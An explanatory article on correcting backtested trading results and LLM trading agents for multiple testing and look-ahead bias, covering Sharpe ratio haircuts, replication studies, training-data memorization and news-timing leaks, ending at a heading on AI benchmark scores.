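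Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years. Its t-statistic is √10, or 3.16, which has a p-value of 0.0016 if the estimate follows a bell curve. If the researcher tried ten strategies, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by ten, giving 0.016. A single test with that p-value would have a t-statistic of 2.42, so the corrected Sharpe ratio is 2.42 ÷ √10, or 0.76. With 200 trials, the p-value rises to 0.31 and the corrected Sharpe ratio falls to 0.32.

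A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over the same ten years has a p-value of 0.11. Multiplying by ten gives 1.1, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the researcher uses 1. The matching t-statistic is zero, and so is the haircut Sharpe ratio.

| Sharpe ratio over ten years | p-value | Haircut ratio, 10 trials | Haircut ratio, 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.0016 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
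| 1.5 | 0.000002 | 1.35 | 1.12 |
| 2.0 | below 0.000001 | 1.88 | 1.72 |

A flat 50% discount would leave the weakest strategy in the table with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25 even when no evidence for it remains. It would also cut the strongest strategy's ratio from 2.0 to 1.0, although even 200 trials justify a reduction of only 14%. For a ratio of 1.0 over ten years, halving is correct only if the researcher ran about 73 trials.

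Harvey and Liu show the same pattern with well-known strategies. Buying stocks that are cheap relative to their earnings and betting against expensive ones had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43. "Betting against beta", which favours stocks with little exposure to the market, had a ratio of 0.78. With 50 trials, the haircut is almost 50% for the earnings-based strategy and 7.9% for betting against beta. Part of the difference comes from record length. The earnings-based record covers less than 50 years, while the t-statistic of 7.29 for betting against beta implies about 87 years of data. With 50 years of data, the haircut for betting against beta would have been about 13%.

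Harvey and Liu's rule that the haircut is at most 25% for Sharpe ratios above 1.0 also depends on the length of the record. The rule fits about 20 years of data and up to 100 trials. With ten years of data and 100 trials, a ratio of 1.0 falls to 0.45. Most LLM trading agents have much shorter records. Over one year, a Sharpe ratio of 2 falls to 0.75 with ten trials and to zero with 22. FinMem's six-month result on Tesla would fall to zero with 18 trials.

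The haircut ratio is the Sharpe ratio that would be equally convincing if the researcher had run only one trial. It is not a forecast, and a strategy whose haircut ratio is zero could still have a true ratio of 0.5. Some of the zeros also arise because the Bonferroni correction is approximate. For independent trials, the exact adjusted p-value is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which reduces a reported ratio of 0.5 to 0.12 after ten trials.

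### Three ways to adjust the p-values

Harvey and Liu compare three adjustments, which limit two kinds of error. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. If an investor selects 40 strategies and two turn out to be worthless, they have made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the discoveries are false.

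The Bonferroni and Holm adjustments limit the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of trials, *M*. Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by *M*, the next smallest by *M* − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the researcher uses the earlier value instead.

The Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli adjustment (BHY) limits the false discovery rate. It starts from the largest p-value and works down. The researcher multiplies the p-value in position *i*, counting from the smallest, by

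*M* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*) ÷ *i*

and uses the adjusted value of the next larger p-value if that is lower. The sum in brackets makes the method valid however the trials are correlated. Without it, the method is more lenient but requires trials that are independent or positively correlated.

Harvey and Liu apply all three to six p-values:

| Original | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
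| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

Five of the six strategies pass an ordinary 5% test. One passes after the Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and four after BHY. For the fourth strategy, Holm gives 3 × 0.0135, or 0.041, which is lower than the third strategy's 0.051, so the researcher uses 0.051. BHY gives 6 × 2.45 ÷ 4 × 0.0135, or 0.0496. Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted. The usual version of BHY would multiply it by 2.45, which would raise the last two strategies' adjusted p-values to 0.13 and 0.15 without changing which strategies pass.

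Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance. They think avoiding even a single error makes sense for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, but that an investor with many strategies can tolerate a few bad ones. Their argument is weaker for a researcher who tries many versions of an LLM trading agent and reports only the best. The reader cares about that one version, so the family-wise error rate is more relevant. BHY can also be stricter than Bonferroni and Holm. In the table, it raises the best strategy's p-value to 0.0496, while the other two raise it only to 0.030.

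Holm and BHY also require the p-values of the other trials, which readers usually don't have. Harvey and Liu's program simulates them from a statistical model of published investment strategies. In one example, a researcher runs 100 trials and reports a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years, where each month's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous month's. Adjusting for this correlation lowers the ratio to 0.91, and BHY then lowers it to 0.44. The result depends on the other trials resembling published strategies, which may not be the case when the trials are different prompts for a language model.

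The program can also calculate the return a strategy needs to pass. With 20 years of data and a volatility of 10% a year, a strategy must earn 4.4% a year to pass a single test at the 5% significance level, or 7.4% under BHY with 300 trials.

### Where the t-statistic threshold of 3 comes from

The model of published strategies comes from Harvey, Liu and Zhu's *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), which treats decades of academic finance as one large search. In 313 papers, they counted 316 proposed factors, meaning characteristics or risks that might explain why some stocks earn more than others. Most of the papers studied overlapping periods of the same market. Researchers published about one new factor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year in the last nine years of the sample.

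If those 316 factors were the only ones anyone had tested, a new factor would need a t-statistic of 3.78 under Bonferroni or 3.64 under Holm. Under BHY, it would need 2.78 to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, or 3.39 to keep it at 1%. But researchers rarely publish factors that fail, so the real number of trials must be higher.

To estimate the missing trials, Harvey and colleagues assumed that the t-statistics of all factors ever tried follow a smooth distribution, and that journals mainly publish its upper end. They inferred the whole distribution from the published part, simulated the missing results and applied the three adjustments again. They estimated that 71% of the factors tried are missing, which raises the thresholds at the 5% level to 4.01 for Bonferroni, 3.96 for Holm and 3.18 for BHY. They chose the lowest of these as the minimum, which is the source of the common advice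 that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3. They would accept a somewhat lower threshold for a factor derived from economic theory, but consider 2 too low for any factor.

A second model in the same paper allows factors to be correlated and estimates how many are worthless. With a correlation of 0.2, which they consider the most realistic, the model estimates that researchers had tried about 1,378 factors and that 56% had a real return. A threshold of 2.27 is then enough to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, while keeping it at 1% requires about 3.

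A strict threshold also excludes many strategies that work. Harvey and colleagues estimate that real factors have an average Sharpe ratio of 0.44. Over 20 years, such a factor would have an expected t-statistic of about 2 and only about a 15% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3. An LLM trading agent with one year of data would need a Sharpe ratio of 3 to reach that threshold.

A t-statistic threshold of 3 also does not suit every search. Under a Bonferroni correction, it allows for about 18 trials. A researcher who tried 200 prompts would need a t-statistic of 3.66, while one who tested only one idea would need about 2.

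### What happened to published strategies afterwards

New data give a more direct check on a strategy than any adjustment to the old data, but they take years to arrive. Holding out part of the existing data involves a trade-off, which Harvey and Liu illustrate with a researcher who has 1,000 observations. If the researcher holds out half, some good strategies will look bad in the shortened search and never reach the final test, but if only 100 are held out, the final test is too short to separate the good strategies from the lucky ones. Harvey and Liu tentatively suggest keeping the strategies that pass both a holdout test and a multiple-testing correction on the full data.

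Enough time has passed to see how published strategies did. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. Each predictor is a company characteristic, such as size or recent return, that had forecast which stocks would do better. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the most favourable values and bet against the fifth with the least favourable.

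| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 27 years | 0.582% |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 5 years | 0.402% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff estimate that predictors' returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication, than the same predictors' returns in the original data. Data snooping can explain the first decline, because luck does not carry over to new data. But some investors may have read an early draft and started trading on it, which would also reduce returns. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that snooping and similar biases could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication.

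Their other results support this explanation. After publication, trading in the affected stocks increased, as did short selling of those predicted to perform poorly. Returns fell less where trading was difficult, among illiquid stocks and those whose prices moved a lot independently of the market.

The 26% limit applies to the returns that McLean and Pontiff could reproduce, and 12 of the 97 predictors had t-statistics below 1.5 even in the original period. Harvey and colleagues argue that the true decline may be larger because some of the published return had disappeared before the comparison began. Leaving out those 12 predictors changes the estimates only slightly, to 28% and 59%, but doesn't answer the objection.

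A Bonferroni haircut would have overestimated the first decline, which occurred before publication. The reproduced predictors had an average t-statistic of 3.6. With 316 trials, Bonferroni reduces that by 54%, about twice the actual decline. It overcorrects here because it compares each result with the best of 316 worthless strategies, while many of the published predictors seem to have been real.

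Individual backtests have been much less reliable than published predictors. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people could write and backtest their own strategies. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its performance on at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was also larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more often, as we would expect from data snooping.

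Short records account for some of this failure. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that measured them perfectly would have explained only about 11% of the variation over the following six months. The link between more backtesting and a larger gap is therefore stronger evidence of snooping than the 2.5% figure, although people may also have run more backtests on strategies that were harder to get right.

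### Are most published findings false?

Harvey and colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) found further support for this view in *Replicating Anomalies*, which retested 452 published patterns in stock returns. They weighted companies by market value and limited the influence of the smallest ones, which are expensive to trade. After these changes, 65% of the patterns had a t-statistic below 1.96, and 82% were below 2.78, the lower BHY threshold from Harvey and colleagues.

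Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated 153 factors together, so that evidence for one factor also counted towards similar ones, and found that most of them replicated. Most also worked in new data from 93 countries.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, makes a simpler argument against the pessimists. If no strategy had a real return, about 5% would still have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. Chen and two co-authors had produced about 29,000 strategies by mechanically combining items from company accounts, and 33% of them passed this test. Luck can account for at most 5 of those 33 percentage points, so at most 15% of the discoveries are false. This limit also holds for published findings if, as Chen assumes, researchers guided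 by theory find real predictors at least as often as a blind search does. In three separate studies of mechanical searches, at least 20% of strategies generally passed, which puts the limit at 25%.

The 15% limit allows for all 29,000 strategies being worthless, but too few of them have small t-statistics for that to be true. About 38% of worthless strategies should have a t-statistic between −0.5 and 0.5. Only about 6,300 of the strategies, or 21%, did, so at most 56% can be worthless. This lowers the limit on false discoveries from 15% to 9%.

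Harvey and colleagues' model gives almost the same figure. Of its 1,378 factors, about 612 (44%) are worthless, and about 31 of those would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The model has 353 discoveries in total, so about 9% are false. The paper also tries a version with more hidden trials, where 72% of 2,696 factors are worthless. Even then, at most about 28% of the discoveries would be false.

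The two sides reach opposite conclusions from similar numbers because they define a false factor differently. Chen argues that Harvey and colleagues call a factor false when it falls short of the raised threshold. Chen calls a factor false only if its true average return is zero. A factor with a t-statistic of 2.5 is false by the first definition but may well be real. Chen's argument is stronger, because a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all worthless factors also excludes many good ones. Chen's definition is better for estimating what share of past findings were flukes, but an investor deciding whether to trust one new result may still want a high threshold.

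The choice of stocks matters too. Many of the original studies gave every company equal weight, so thousands of tiny companies could dominate the result. A pattern can be real among those companies and absent among large ones, so Hou, Xue and Zhang's failed replications partly show where a pattern holds. But weighting alone doesn't settle the dispute, because Chen also examined returns weighted by company size and adjusted for market exposure, and estimated that at least 82% of discoveries were true.

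Chen uses "true" to mean that the average return in the original period was not just luck. A true strategy may still be unprofitable, because the return may have faded since and trading costs may exceed it. Chen cites research that found published strategies unprofitable in recent years once the gap between buying and selling prices was included.

It is harder to settle whether the t-statistic threshold should be 3 than whether most published findings are true. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, points out that the first question depends on unpublished results, while there is plenty of data about published ones. Harvey and colleagues first assumed that journals published half of the factors with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57. When they assumed a third instead, their estimate of the share of tried factors that were real fell from 56% to 28%, and the threshold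 for a 5% false discovery rate rose from 2.27 to 2.76.

In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Chen and Zimmermann (2018) estimated that correcting for publication bias reduces the returns of 156 published strategies by only 12% on average, which is within McLean and Pontiff's limit of 26%. Chen and Zimmermann also found that a threshold of 1.8 was enough for predictors that had passed a journal's review. Because that review had already removed weaker candidates, the lower threshold is not suitable for judging a strategy that nobody has checked.

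### When a blind search finds something real

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built the 29,000 strategies for *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They took 242 items such as inventory, debt and market value, divided them by one another in every reasonable combination, and did the same with yearly changes. For each of about 200 published predictors, they found the ratios that had a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years as the original study. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return on average, and the ratios from the blind search kept 51%.

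The search also found many of the same ideas as academics. In data from 1963 to 1980 alone, its strongest results involved company investment, new debt, new shares and changes in inventory, which researchers published as predictors years or decades later. On average, these strategies earned as much from 1981 to 2004 as they had from 1963 to 1980. After 2004, they earned only 40% as much, and published predictors weakened too.

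Both groups lost about half their return, so the old 50% discount describes the average fairly well. But the average combines luck with real changes in the market, and it is a poor guide to any one strategy. Chen and colleagues provide a way to check whether stronger results hold up better, as the haircut formula implies. Each year, they sorted the strategies into five groups by average return over the previous 30 years and measured the next year's return. The table shows the three groups with the most negative returns, which an investor could profit from by betting against the strategies.

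| Average t-statistic, equal weights | Decline, equal weights | Average t-statistic, weighted by size | Decline, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.2 | 17% | −2.1 | 57% |
| −2.5 | 35% | −1.0 | 64% |
| −1.2 | 76% | −0.3 | 63% |

When companies were weighted equally, the strongest group lost the smallest share of its return, as the formula implies. When they were weighted by size, returns fell by about 60% in all three groups. The results therefore give the formula some support, mainly for portfolios with many small companies.

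A blind search succeeds only if the data contain something to find. In slides about the study, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a second search, through 3,000 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols. The winners' returns afterwards averaged zero. This search involved about a tenth as many trials as the search through company accounts, so the usual corrections would discount its results less. A correction based only on the number of trials can't account for how plausible the candidates were. The slides also acknowledge that Harvey and Liu disagreed about mined strategies in a 2020 paper, which estimated that nearly all such discoveries were false. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a misreading of the statistical method.

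The reason to trust published predictors is that large t-statistics are far more common among them than luck would produce. There is no comparable evidence for LLM trading agents. If Wang's 91 runs were independent and none had any skill, we would expect four or five to have an alpha with a t-statistic above 2 or below −2, but none did. Because the runs overlap so much, we cannot conclude that all such agents lack skill, but we also see no sign that searching through them would be more like searching through company accounts than through ticker symbols.

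## What do these corrections find, and miss, in an LLM agent's own search?

A correction for multiple trials needs an accurate count of them, and papers on LLM trading agents rarely give one. Gencay got one by having a program backtest each trading strategy that a language model proposed and log the result. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio then uses the logged number of trials.

The model assembles each strategy from a menu of approved parts, such as momentum over 252 days, instead of writing code. It also picks a rule for turning the signals into a portfolio. The program checks each part as the model adds it and returns an error message if it is invalid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, produced 99 usable strategies out of 100 this way. In a comparison run without these checks, where a model wrote whole strategies as JSON, all 60 were unusable.

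Each proposal started from one of twenty hints, such as momentum or low volatility. The strategies traded the 200 most heavily traded stocks from a list of 453 large US companies, and paid commissions, spreads and fees for borrowing shares. The search could use only data from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 as a holdout.

### What the logged searches produced

GPT-4.1's best strategy was contrarian and combined recent price swings with unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio from 2017 to 2021 was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. With 102 trials in the log, including a few reference strategies, the luck threshold was 1.21. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio was therefore 0.86, short of the required 0.95. In the holdout years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

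| Strategy | Deflated Sharpe Ratio | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's long search | 0.86 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's search | 0.18 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Best of five short GPT-4.1 searches | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.59 to 0.70 | 26% to 33% |
| All stocks in equal amounts | 0.99 | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |

The last two rows count as one trial each, because nobody searched for them.

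Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used more different combinations of features than GPT-4.1 (39 against 22), but its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.44, even in the years used to select it.

Each of the five short searches had 18 trials. All five winners made money in the holdout years, with Sharpe ratios close to that of holding the stocks, but none had a Deflated Sharpe Ratio near 0.95. These results only weakly confirm each other, because all five strategies traded on sudden increases in volatility and three were nearly identical. All five also did better in the holdout than the winner of the long search, although their Deflated Sharpe Ratios were much lower. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio measures the strength of the evidence against luck, and it can rank strategies quite differently from their later returns.

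The long search's best strategy was harder to reject than its collapse suggests. A threshold of 1.21 implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. With that spread, the best of 102 independent strategies with no skill would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in only about 2% of searches. A Bonferroni correction gives a p-value of about 0.016, so the strategy would have passed Harvey and Liu's test at the 5% level, with a haircut Sharpe ratio of 1.08.

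The number of trials is also debatable, because the log shows exactly how many backtests the agent ran but not how many independent trials they amount to. The 99 proposals used only 22 combinations of features, so many were similar. If we count each combination as one trial and keep the same spread, the threshold drops to about 0.93 and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio rises to about 0.96, which passes. Gencay counted every proposal as a separate trial, which is the cautious choice, and the holdout result supports it. Even so, the 95% interval for the holdout Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy could still have a modest edge.

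The log also leaves out trials that other people ran. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on a great deal of research on which strategies work, some of it based on the same years. Lo and MacKinlay described this problem, and no log of the agent's own work can fix it.

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a later paper, applies the correction during the search, so the standard for accepting a new strategy rises as the number of trials grows.

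### What did pass

A test that rejects every strategy does little to separate good ones from bad. Four years of data are too few for even SPY's Sharpe ratio of 0.67 to be statistically significant (its t-statistic is about 1.3). Gencay therefore ran a second experiment on 39 funds holding stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, with a nine-year holdout from 2017 to 2025. A strategy counted as certified if the 95% interval for its holdout Sharpe ratio was entirely above zero.

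Two passive holdings passed the test. SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of all 39 funds had 0.71 (interval 0.07 to 1.46). They passed because markets rose, not because of skill, but they show that it is possible to pass the test.

The agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 in the earlier years to −0.23 in the holdout, where it lost 21%. The probability of backtest overfitting, calculated without the holdout, was 80%, which was a warning sign. In the long search on stocks it had been only 1%. A well-documented trend-following strategy gained 55% over the nine years and still failed, with an interval from −0.13 to 1.24. A portfolio with random weights gained 23%, so a profit on held-out data is weak evidence by itself.

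Gencay also submitted a trading system he had used himself. On gold, it gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold rose 257%. The test counted the system as a single trial, which favors the system because Gencay had developed it during the first period.

The study's only author built both the search and the tests. He published the evaluation code and the full search records, but not the whole platform. The agents could use only prices and trading volumes, so the results don't cover agents that read news or company accounts.

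The 453 stocks are also all current companies, except for eight that were delisted during the period. Gencay argues that this survivorship bias makes the active strategies look better, which would make their failure more convincing. It does help a strategy that buys stocks after a fall, as the contrarian winner did, but it can make the many strategies that also bet against weak companies look worse.

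### A strategy that saw the next day's return

Gencay's most important result comes from a strategy that used future data. He gave it each stock's next-day return, a feature that no agent could select. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 from 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 in the holdout years. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00, the maximum.

The correction worked as designed. It tests only whether luck could explain the result, and a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 over five years is too high for that. That ratio corresponds to a t-statistic of about 78, and the number of trials of worthless strategies needed to produce one by chance has more than 1,300 digits. But ruling out luck establishes skill only if the program computed each backtest from information available at the time, and the correction's inputs can't be used to check whether it did.

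A holdout doesn't help either, since the strategy also uses the next day's return there. Cross-validation fails too, because a strategy like this ranks first on every part of the data.

A small leak is more dangerous than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 34.7, because its results look plausible. If a leak adds 0.05% a day to a strategy whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it raises the yearly Sharpe ratio by about 0.8. The result looks like that of an ordinary good strategy, and collecting more data with the same leak would only make it more statistically significant.

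Gencay has the agent choose from a menu of parts that use data only up to the current day, and the program holds each position from the next day. This stops the agent from choosing a feature that uses future data, but it can't remove information already in the language model.

### How a model can see the future without a data error

A backtest of 2022 can be contaminated even with the correct date on every price and headline, if the model's training data covered that year. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested the memory of GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. For some past dates, the model gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500. They also asked it whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones,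 so the instruction made no difference. For the few quarters tested after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

Wang's test of how well models remember individual stocks is closer to what a trading agent does. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. After its training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25. Other models recalled less, with correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B, so recall has to be measured for each model.

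Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a researcher can't tell from a model's output what it would have said without training on later events. Suppose a model rates an optimistic 2007 article about housing as bad news. It may have spotted a real weakness in the article, or its training on the 2008 crisis may have changed how it reads such articles. The rating is the same in both cases. A bad forecast doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of later events either, because it may be acting ignorant as the prompt asked.

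A model's memory of past markets matters less when it designs rules than when it picks trades. In Gencay's search, the program applied each rule to every stock on every date, so remembering that Nvidia rose in 2023 would have helped little. The model could still favour rules that its training data reported as successful in those years. Both models' training data probably covered part of the holdout period too, but their strategies still failed.

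### How much memory adds to returns

Estimates of the effect of memory on returns vary widely.

The largest drops in measured performance come from comparing a period before a model's training cutoff with one after it. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents, including FinMem, FinCon and TradingAgents, on Nasdaq-100 stocks with GPT-4o. It compared two half-years when the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024, after the cutoff.

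*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used a similar design with five large technology stocks. Three ordinary models beat buying and holding by 14 to 21 percentage points in 2021. In the second half of 2024 they ranged from 3 points behind to 4 points ahead, a fall of 15 to 22 points. The margin changed by about 1 point or less for three commercial models that the company PiT-Inference sells as having no knowledge after January 2020.

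Both comparisons are weaker than they look. Six months of data give a very noisy Sharpe ratio, and the five agents in *Profit Mirage* all used the same language model in the same two markets. Benhenda's controls, which have no memory, also shifted between the two periods. A rule that bought recent losers fell by 11 points, random trading fell by 10, and a moving-average rule gained 10. The ordinary models fell further than any of these, which suggests that memory played a part, but two half-years and five stocks are too little data to estimate how large a part.

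Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. FinMem's predictions stayed the same 82% of the time, and TradingAgents' 69% of the time. This shows that the agents' predictions depended little on their inputs. It doesn't prove that the agents used memory instead, because the predictions of an agent that always outputs "buy" would stay the same 100% of the time.

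A better comparison keeps the period fixed and changes the model's training data. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a separate version of their model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by then. A statistical model used each version's reading of company news to forecast the next day's returns, and a simulated portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the best forecasts and shorted the tenth with the worst. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, similarly trained twelve models and asked them whether each of 61,290 sets of headlines was good or bad for the company's stock. They ran the same test on models from Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

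| Model limited to earlier text | Its Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio of a model that had read later text |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT (He and colleagues) | 4.80 | 4.90 (Llama 3.1) |
| DatedGPT (Yan and colleagues) | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B (Kelly and colleagues) | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned (Kelly and colleagues) | 0.86 | 1.46 |

These ratios are high because the portfolios trade many stocks every day, and trading costs would take much of the return. The differences between the columns matter more. He and colleagues found no significant gap between ChronoBERT and Llama 3.1, even though Llama 3.1 is more than fifty times the size. The other three rows each compare models from the same family on the same headlines, and the versions trained on later text did better each time. In the DatedGPT comparison, Yan and colleagues found that this advantage was far too large to be chance (t-statistic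 10.65).

Kelly and colleagues also found a result in the opposite direction when they used their models to build monthly portfolios from news between 2014 and 2020. The fine-tuned version limited to earlier text did better than the one trained on the whole period. They suggest that later text may change how a model represents news without making it more useful for forecasting returns.

On this evidence, look-ahead bias somewhat inflates the measured return from news-based trading but doesn't account for most of it. The effect could be larger for an LLM trading agent, because the models tested here are small, which tends to mean less memorization, and they forecast one day for thousands of companies. An agent that chooses among Tesla, Nvidia and Apple over several months could benefit from having memorized only a few famous trends.

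Yet Wang found little sign of this in 43 pairs of runs. Agents that saw real names and dates returned only 1.3 percentage points more than agents that didn't, mostly because they held more stock.

### News that arrives too early

Ordinary mistakes with dates also cause look-ahead bias, and the bias can be just as large. Wang's headline rule earned 0.32% a trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% a trade with correct timing. In the date-matched version, trades on headlines published after the market closed earned 1.03% each. The remaining trades must have lost about 0.15% each, so the whole profit came from news that nobody could have traded on at that price.

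The same error can make many kinds of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 groups by subject and whether they were good or bad for the company. Five groups appeared to predict the next day's return, with t-statistics of at least 2, when headlines were matched by date. None did when headlines were matched by publication time and trades were made at the next opening price. For example, betting against a stock on bad earnings news seemed to earn 0.79% with date matching, but only 0.08% was left at the next opening price.

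However, giving the agents the evening's headlines early did not raise their returns, because their orders still went through at the next day's opening price, which already reflected the news. A leak raises returns only if the backtest also lets the agent trade at a price that doesn't yet reflect the news, so a tester has to check the timing of both the news and the trades.

Search tools can also leak information from after the simulated date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* cites a case where a search limited to documents from before 2020 still returned results shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Websites edit old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank pages partly by what later turned out to be important. An agent that searches the web during a backtest therefore needs an archive of pages as they stood on the simulated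 date.

### What the remedies cost

Leaks in the data or the code take the least computation to find. Wang's method needs no new calls to the language model. It replays an agent's recorded answers on a copy of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future must have reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks, including one that revealed the next day's return, as Gencay's cheating strategy did. The check found all 48 when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision, but missed 12 when the days were chosen at fixed points in the period. It can't detect the model's memory of what the market did, because that knowledge is already inside the model.

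Hiding names and dates also takes little effort, but a model can often infer them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed every name, number, place and date from the transcript of a company's call with investors and gave it to GPT-4o. The text still mentioned production delays, a large order and "the location of our design centers", and the model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. It recognized every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Hiding more detail makes recognition harder but also removes information that a real investor would have had, so if the agent then does badly, nobody can tell whether it lacked skill or information.

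Testing after the training cutoff removes most of the problem but shortens the test. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so Wang's data included only about four and a half months after it, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.6. Older models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose January 2025 cutoff left almost two years of later data by the same point, allow a longer test, but their results may not apply to their successors. Stated cutoffs aren't fully reliable either, since some models have given specific details about later events.

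Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a few months of data from after a model's training cutoff can't distinguish real skill from memory that no longer helps, so adding them to a long backtest as a check, as some researchers do, doesn't work. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's accuracy depends on what it has memorized, but the test doesn't remove the bias.

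Models trained only on text from before the test period allow long backtests without this bias. A version whose training text ends in 1999 leaves more than two decades to test on. But these models are less capable. The strongest one from Kelly and colleagues has 4 billion parameters and averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and language. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 69% at the same size and 59% at a quarter of the size. Kelly and colleagues describe the sacrifice as very small, but on one set of easy science questions their model scored 54%, compared with 82% for Gemma 3.

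All of these models are also far weaker than the ones people use as trading agents, so a long backtest with them can't show how a current model would have traded. They are more useful for measuring the bias itself, as Yan and colleagues did. Each round of training DatedGPT takes about 2,000 hours of GPU time, which is expensive for a university, and a model as capable as current ones would cost vastly more. There may not be enough text from before 2000 to train such a model.

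Live trading prevents every kind of look-ahead bias, but it is slow, can't be repeated, and does not reduce data-snooping bias. The best of 100 agents with no skill will look as good after a year of live trading as after a one-year backtest.

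## Do the trading corrections work on AI benchmark scores?

Most of the corrections from finance work on benchmark scores with small changes if a developer scores many versions of a model on one benchmark and keeps every version's result on every test item. Correcting the scores is harder when outsiders don't know how many versions there were.

| Backtest | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strategy or configuration | Model version, prompt or setting |
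| Trading day | Test item |
| Market baseline | Comparison model |
| Day's return minus the baseline's | 1 if only the new variant solves the item, −1 if only the comparison model does, otherwise 0 |
| Years of data | Number of items |
| Block of consecutive days | Group of related items |

The average of the 1s, 0s and −1s is the difference between the two models' scores. The scores depend partly on luck because the items are a sample of the questions the benchmark's writers could have asked, and another sample would have given different scores. For a model that solves 80% of items, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*), which is 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 5.7 points with 50.

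### A lead of four points

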